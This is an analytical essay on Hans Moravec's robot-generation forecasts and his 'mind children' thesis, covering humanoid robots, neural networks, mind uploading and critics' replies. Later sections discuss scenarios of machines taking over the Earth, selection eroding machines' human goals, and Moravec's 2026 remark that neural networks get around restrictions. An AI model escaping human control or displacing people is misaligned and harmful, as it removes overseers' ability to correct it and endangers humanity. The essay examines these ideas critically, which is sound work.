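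The accounts of Agility Robotics, which makes humanoids for warehouses, show revenue of $174,362 and no robot sales in the first half of 2026. Its flagship customer was using three of its robots. The company also had a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, due to ship in 2027. That works out at $300,000 each, about the price of a house, though the total may cover more than the robots. The buyer is a related party, so the order is weaker evidence of demand than one from an independent customer would be.

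Moravec expected learning robots to "find jobs everywhere" by this stage, and thought the industry supporting them could become the largest on earth. Both the robots and the industry are far behind that forecast.

The industry's enthusiasm for legged robots may be part of the problem. Moravec put his first robots on wheels because legs used too much power. Biswas also thinks wheels are better for simple jobs, such as moving a block, because a stable base makes planning much easier. The usual argument for humanoids is that they could use buildings and tools designed for people. Biswas replied that this assumes a working humanoid robot, which he thought did not yet exist.

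In the same AIhub discussion, Sabine Hauert, a roboticist at the University of Bristol, questioned the need for a universal machine. She suggested that many specialised robots working together might match a person's range of abilities. This seems plausible for a warehouse but less convincing for a small flat, where the owner would have to buy and store every robot, and where one adaptable machine would be worth much more.

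### How the fourth generation was meant to reason

Moravec expected two lines of research to meet in the 2030s. Roboticists would give machines human-like perception and movement while the conventional AI industry kept improving its reasoning programs.

The world model connects simulation to reasoning because it holds explicit facts that a raw camera image lacks. To simulate a kitchen, a robot must first work out what is in it, including facts such as that a knife is on the countertop or that the robot is holding a cup. A reasoning program can use these facts to plan. If the robot were told to chop an onion while its only usable hand held the cup, the program could deduce that the robot must put the cup down before picking up the knife.

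Companies are now joining reasoning programs to robots in a different way. Rogers's *Google DeepMind wants to build an AI brain* describes the company's effort to put Gemini, its general-purpose AI model, inside humanoids. Gemini can take in both images and text, so it does not need a simulator to turn the camera's view into a list of facts first. A robot may still benefit from a world model to predict the effects of its actions. But Moravec put reasoning after imagery mainly because reasoning programs could not handle raw camera data, and that is no longer true.

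### Reasoning arrived before the robots

In 2026, AI helped settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics, while robots still had trouble handling vegetables. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model, the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

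This seems to contradict the essay's order, in which reasoning comes last. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026) is a list that an admirer prepared, with help from AI, for an interviewer. One question is whether models that reason well without a body invalidate Moravec's thesis. Another is whether deep learning, the training of large neural networks, joined his two lines of research or bypassed both.

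Moravec has a good defence, because the four stages describe robots and he expected superhuman reasoning programs to develop separately. He wrote that the programs of "40 years from now", about 2031, "should be quite superhuman". On this reading, the Riemann proof counts as a success for the essay's forecast, about five years early. He had also observed the gap between reasoning and handling objects, which continues today, among the robots of his own time.

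The defence works for the date of superhuman reasoning, but less well for Moravec's account of where common sense would come from. He thought that a robot's simulator would supply the everyday knowledge that reasoning programs lacked. Instead, AI models learned much of it from text and images that people had already produced. A current model that has never touched a bicycle can explain why an antibiotic won't fix one.

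The robot generations have also overlapped. Developers used simulated practice, a third-generation method, to train machines that could not yet do the first generation's jobs. They now put advanced reasoning models into robots that still lack reliable hands. Moravec's sequence still ranks reasonably well what is hard for a robot to do well, but it poorly predicted the order in which researchers would find useful methods.

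Deep learning seems to have partly bypassed the two lines and partly joined them. It produced strong reasoning without any contribution from robots, and the same kind of network now connects that reasoning to cameras and robot arms.

### The fad that worked

Moravec did not expect neural networks to do any of this. Near the end of the essay, he lists five "well publicized fads" of the 1980s that supporters had offered as solutions to AI or robot control: expert systems, the programming language Prolog, neural nets, fuzzy logic and massive parallelism. He complains that each produced a few simple demonstrations and then got stuck on real problems.

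This was a common view at the time. According to Fortune (2026), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who championed neural networks, was still outside the mainstream of AI in 1983, which concentrated on manipulating symbols by rules. His side disagreed with Moravec about method but agreed about priorities. Hinton told the writer Yascha Mounk that the neural-network approach was to understand perception, intuition and motor control first, and to worry about reasoning later.

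Two of Moravec's five fads, neural nets and massive parallelism, became the basis of modern AI, but he was closer to this outcome than his list suggests. In the same passage he wrote that the programs that worked relatively well in vision, robot control and speech all relied on "massive numerical computations", including statistics and vector algebra. He added that array processors, add-ons that perform operations rapidly on long streams of numbers, could speed up these computations. Modern neural networks consist largely of such calculations and run on chips that do a similar job to array processors. But he thought modest amounts of parallelism would be enough, whereas today's AI chips perform thousands of operations at once.

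In April 2026 Moravec, 77 and retired, gave *New York* magazine an interview after many years out of public view. According to a Chinese retelling, 虎嗅网's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), he thinks AI is broadly on the track he predicted and the rest will not take long. He says he was right that it would need enormous computing power, but concedes that he was wrong to expect people to design an advanced AI's mind in modules, each programmed for a particular ability. Neural networks instead develop their abilities from data.

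Hinton worked on the same corridor as Moravec at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, but Moravec did not take his ideas seriously. He told the interviewer that neural networks had looked to him like a cargo cult, an imitation of the brain's outward structure by people who did not understand how it worked. He was astonished when ChatGPT showed how capable neural networks could be, and he now talks to it about nuclear power and starship design.

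Moravec said the Roborock vacuum cleaner in his house is the first to do what he had hoped for in the 1980s.

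## What did Moravec expect after machines matched humans, and does his argument hold?

The last part of the essay, "Mind Children (2050+)", is about what happens once robots match people at seeing and moving and surpass them at reasoning. Moravec argues that machines will take over the world's work and spread through the universe, and that people should think of them as their children. Even if his forecast were right, he could be wrong about how people should think of the machines, because that is a value judgement.

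### From servants to successors

The argument starts in the essay's opening paragraph. Human minds evolved to hold the skills and memories of a Stone Age life, and people have coped with civilisation by inventing aids such as schooling, written records and, recently, machines. A growing share of essential activity therefore already happens outside human bodies and minds, and Moravec thinks intelligent machines may complete the trend. His steps are:

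| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Robots become indispensable | Forecast |
| They make more of their own decisions and slowly develop purposes of their own | Forecast |
| They can replace people in every essential task, including research and running companies | Forecast |
| Industry moves into space and subsidises the Earth as a nature preserve for humans | Forecast |
| People pass on culture as well as DNA, and culture already contains far more information | Description |
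| Machines that learn human skills and share human goals count as humanity's children | Value judgement that depends on a forecast about the machines' goals |
| Biological heritage then matters much less, and libraries can store it | Value judgement |

The description is sound. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, which fit in less than a gigabyte, and a large library contains far more. But most parents would value a child more than a bigger library, so the amount of information doesn't determine what is worth keeping.

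Moravec also makes two predictions that are in tension: robots will develop purposes of their own, and they will share human goals. Both can be true if the new purposes stay close to human goals. His only reason to expect this is that the machines will learn from people, but learning someone's skills is different from adopting their goals.

### The companies that would support humanity

Moravec doesn't explain in the essay why machines would support a nature preserve. He gave more detail on a panel at the 1993 Vision-21 symposium, which is transcribed in NASA's proceedings. The other panellists were Vernor Vinge, the virtual-reality pioneer Myron Krueger and Carol Stoker, a NASA researcher who worked on remotely operated robots for exploring Mars.

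The moderator, Geoffrey Landis, asked what purpose computers would have once they were smarter than people. Moravec answered that they would compete against each other and that people would be "out of the game". He expected existing companies to automate every job, from the president to the sales force. Taxes on these companies would support everyone, as if the whole population had retired. At first the companies would compete for people's money, which they would need to buy land and raw materials. Later they would compete for unclaimed territory, probably in space, and dealing with humans would become a tiny part of their business.

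Krueger asked why machines would compete at all. Companies were already so interlocked that he doubted any two were purely rivals, and he pointed out that computers have no drive to reproduce. He suspected they would cooperate and stagnate unless somebody programmed them to compete. Moravec replied that restraint may suit companies in a closed market, where one company's gain is roughly another's loss, but that on a frontier the companies that expand most end up dominant. He said this process needs some variation among companies, which random numbers could supply if nothing better did.

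Moravec's argument was stronger than Krueger's. Bacteria have no wish to compete, but the strains that multiply fastest still take over. For Krueger's machines to stagnate, every company with access to the frontier would have to hold back indefinitely. Vinge added that people with a motive to make robots competitive would probably build the first successful ones. He also pointed out that bacteria exchange genes, so machines that shared their successes might compete in ways nothing like competition among animals.

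### Would selection preserve human values?

This logic also applies to the support of retired humans, which is a problem for Moravec. Suppose two automated companies start at the same size and each earns 10% a year. The first reinvests everything, while the second spends a fifth of its earnings on supporting people and so grows by 8% a year. After 50 years, the first company has about 71% of their combined wealth. After 100 years it has 86%, and after 200 years more than 97%. This happens even if neither company dislikes humans, because the company that doesn't support them has more to reinvest.

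One good reply is that a tax every company has to pay gives none of them an advantage. Another is that while companies still compete for people's money, selection favours machines that please their customers. But a machine can please customers without sharing their goals, and it has less reason to please them once it no longer needs their money. The tax works only while somebody can collect it, and collecting it becomes much harder when most industry is in space.

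Charles Platt raised a similar problem with Moravec in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile for *Wired*. Moravec wanted law-abiding companies to suppress rogue ones, by force if necessary, and antitrust rules to break up any that grew dangerously large. Platt said the system still seemed unstable, and Moravec agreed. He thought everything would depend on how people designed the machines and the laws programmed into them, and he called this design work the most important thing humanity would ever do.

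He also described how it could fail. A company goes out of business and leaves its research division unsupervised in space. The machines evolve, use up the materials around them and eventually want the Earth as well. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," Moravec told Platt, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless" because the machines would be too advanced for people to know what had happened to them. That might make the takeover swift, but it is no reason to think it would be painless.

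By 1993, Moravec was less committed to keeping the Earth as a preserve for humans. At a Vision-21 workshop on his paper "Pigs in Cyberspace", he suggested that the machines might make a deal with humanity in which they would get all of the Earth's raw materials, including human bodies, and people would get an "improved" simulated world to live in. NASA printed this suggestion in the same volume as "The Universal Robot", in which humans keep the Earth.

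The workshop audience doubted the premise that machines would stay competitive. According to notes by Marc Millis of NASA, participants asked whether competitive instincts would last in beings whose intelligence is beyond human comprehension, and whether beings that rarely die would keep a survival instinct. They also asked whether a merged machine mind would get bogged down like a bureaucracy, and whether machines might become addicted to artificial pleasure and ignore the outside world. The last possibility fits Moravec's design well, since his second-generation robots learn from an internal "pleasure" signal, and a machine that could edit its own programs might leave that signal on.

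Moravec's answer to Krueger also applies here. Machines that lose interest in expanding will leave the territory to machines that don't. The survivors will be the ones most devoted to expansion, and there is no reason to expect them to keep human values that slow them down. So selection among companies supports Moravec's forecast that machines would spread, but undercuts his claim that they would share our goals.

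### Joining the machines

Moravec recognised that life on the preserve might seem pointless, with machines trying to describe their discoveries in baby talk. The essay therefore offers individuals a way to become machines themselves:

1. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a fully conscious patient. It places a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain and scans the first few millimetres.
2. The surgeon writes a program that imitates this layer and runs it on a nearby computer.
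3. The patient and the surgeon compare the program's signals with those of the real layer, and the surgeon adjusts the program until they almost match.
4. The program takes over the layer's work, and the hand removes the tissue.
5. The surgeon repeats this layer by layer until the skull is empty. It then lifts its hand, the old body dies, and the simulated mind wakes up in a new body.

The surgeon's program probably needs more computing power than the essay's estimate of 10¹³ operations per second. That estimate relies on efficient shortcuts, and the program has much less room for them because it has to reproduce the signals at every depth the hand passes through.

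The new mind also has a speed control, which the patient turns up from 1 to 10,000. An object dropped from about 1.2 metres takes half a second to land, but to the faster mind the fall would seem to last about 83 minutes. A friend's three-second sentence would seem to last more than eight hours, which agrees with the essay's remark that sentences would take hours.

The patient could use those 83 minutes to decide whether to catch the object, but the new body would be no faster. If its arm needed a third of a second to reach the object, the movement would seem to take almost an hour. Running a brain at this speed would take 10¹⁷ operations per second, even by the essay's low estimate of a brain's computing power. At the slower of the essay's two growth rates, an ordinary computer could run a brain at normal speed in about 2038 and at this speed in about 2064.

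The main objection is that the patient dies and the computer merely runs a copy. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* asks whether gradual replacement solves this problem or only makes the copy easier to accept. Moravec's procedure is meant to solve it by never interrupting the patient's consciousness or even a train of thought, so there is no obvious moment when one person ends and another begins. Platt reports that Moravec made a similar argument in high school, when he asked at what point a person would stop being human if their neurons were replaced one at a time with artificial equivalents.

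This reply has some force, since living bodies also replace much of their material over time and nobody thinks this kills anyone. But the lack of a clear boundary doesn't prove that nothing important changes. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to destroy the heap, but taking enough of them does. The patient's own word is also weak evidence, because if the program sends the same signals as the tissue it replaces, the patient will report feeling fine whether or not the experience has changed.

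Copying a mind raises a harder problem. In "Pigs in Cyberspace", Moravec describes a downloaded personality as a pattern that can move between machines as a program can. Two computers could then run the same pattern at once, and both minds would remember being the patient. They would be two people, so they couldn't both be the one person who had the operation. If only the pattern matters, the slow surgery is unnecessary, because scanning and destroying the brain would work just as well. If continuity matters, the surgery may save the patient, but copying the mind to another machine later may not.

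Patients who survived the operation might not stay human for long. In the essay they weaken their sense of boredom and add memory, and their friends complain that they have become more like the machines. "Pigs in Cyberspace" adds an economic reason to change: minds in a computerised universe have to earn their memory and processing time, and a human mind wastes both on simulating a body it doesn't need. Moravec compares such a mind to a deep-sea diver in a heavy suit among dolphins. To keep up, people would drop the simulated body and then buy new ways of thinking from the AIs. He concludes that the resulting mind "could in no sense be considered any longer human". People who joined the machines would therefore still face the competition that threatens the preserve.

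Moravec also thought that machines would recreate past humans out of historical interest, and that this would cost them very little:

- He allows 10¹⁵ bits for a person's brain and a thousand times as much for the body and surroundings, which makes 10¹⁸ bits per person.
- A city of a million people needs 10²⁴ bits.
- The solar system has about 10⁵⁶ atoms. At 100 atoms per bit, it could store 10⁵⁴ bits, or 10³⁰ such cities.

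If these figures are roughly right, the machines would have enough storage to recreate dead people. But they would still have to want to, and the objection about copies is stronger here because nothing continuous connects a dead person to the recreated one.

### Is this a future to want?

Near the end of the 1993 panel, Stoker raised the prospect of people building machines that would put them out of business within 50 years and asked, "is that where we want to be?" Krueger thought people would invent new tasks for themselves, as they had after accepting that oxen were stronger and calculators were better at arithmetic. Moravec argued that civilised life doesn't suit human genes, and that robots could give people back the free time of hunter-gatherers. When Stoker asked about having infinite free time, he said the machines would just become part of the landscape.

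These answers address whether people would be content, but not whether they should choose this future. Krueger suggested that people might not have much choice, since somebody else could get there first.

Other critics were much harsher. Platt reports that Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, complained that Moravec's ideas were as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. The mathematician Roger Penrose twice called some of them "horrific" in an essay for *The New York Review of Books*. Both were responding to the 1988 book *Mind Children*, which is blunter about humanity's fate than the 1991 essay. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, in The New Atlantis, quotes a passage from the book in which the human race has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". But the essay makes the same value judgement, so the criticism applies to it too.

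The comparison with *Mein Kampf* is unfair to Moravec's intentions. He told Platt that he only wanted to give people a choice, and that they would choose each new generation of robots by buying it. But someone who buys a cleaning robot hasn't agreed to the end of humanity, and people who never buy one would share that fate.

Moravec returned to this dispute in his April 2026 interview. In 虎嗅网's Chinese retelling, he remembers a debate in Germany where Weizenbaum said the idea amounted to genocide against biological humans. Moravec thought at the time that no species lasts forever. This is a poor answer, because no person lives forever either, and that doesn't excuse killing anyone.

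Moravec's change of mind about controlling machines' motives matters more for the essay's argument. He once assumed that people would program those motives in every detail, but he now thinks such limits won't work very well, because neural networks already get around restrictions. He concludes that people will have to make way for the machines regardless. The essay calls machines our children partly because they would share our goals and be shaped by our values, and that reason is much weaker if people can't control what the machines want. Moravec also doesn't want to be uploaded himself, because it sounds uncomfortable and a bit painful.

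Some powerful people still admire the idea of machine successors. On 5 October 2026, Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then hands over control. Torres (2026) notes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many people took Musk to mean that machines should replace humans.

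Wright's *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan* (2026) traces this way of thinking back to Moravec and criticises the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. AI companies often argue that if they don't build it, a rival country will, which makes sense only if somebody is bound to build it. Moravec held a similar view in 1995, when he compared people like himself to mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder.

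Wright's own evidence doesn't fully fit his picture of an industry set on replacing humanity. He reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for leading AI companies to slow down, and that Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the call. Endorsing a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out, but calling for one would make little sense if nobody could affect the pace, so the episode gives some support to Wright's case against inevitability.
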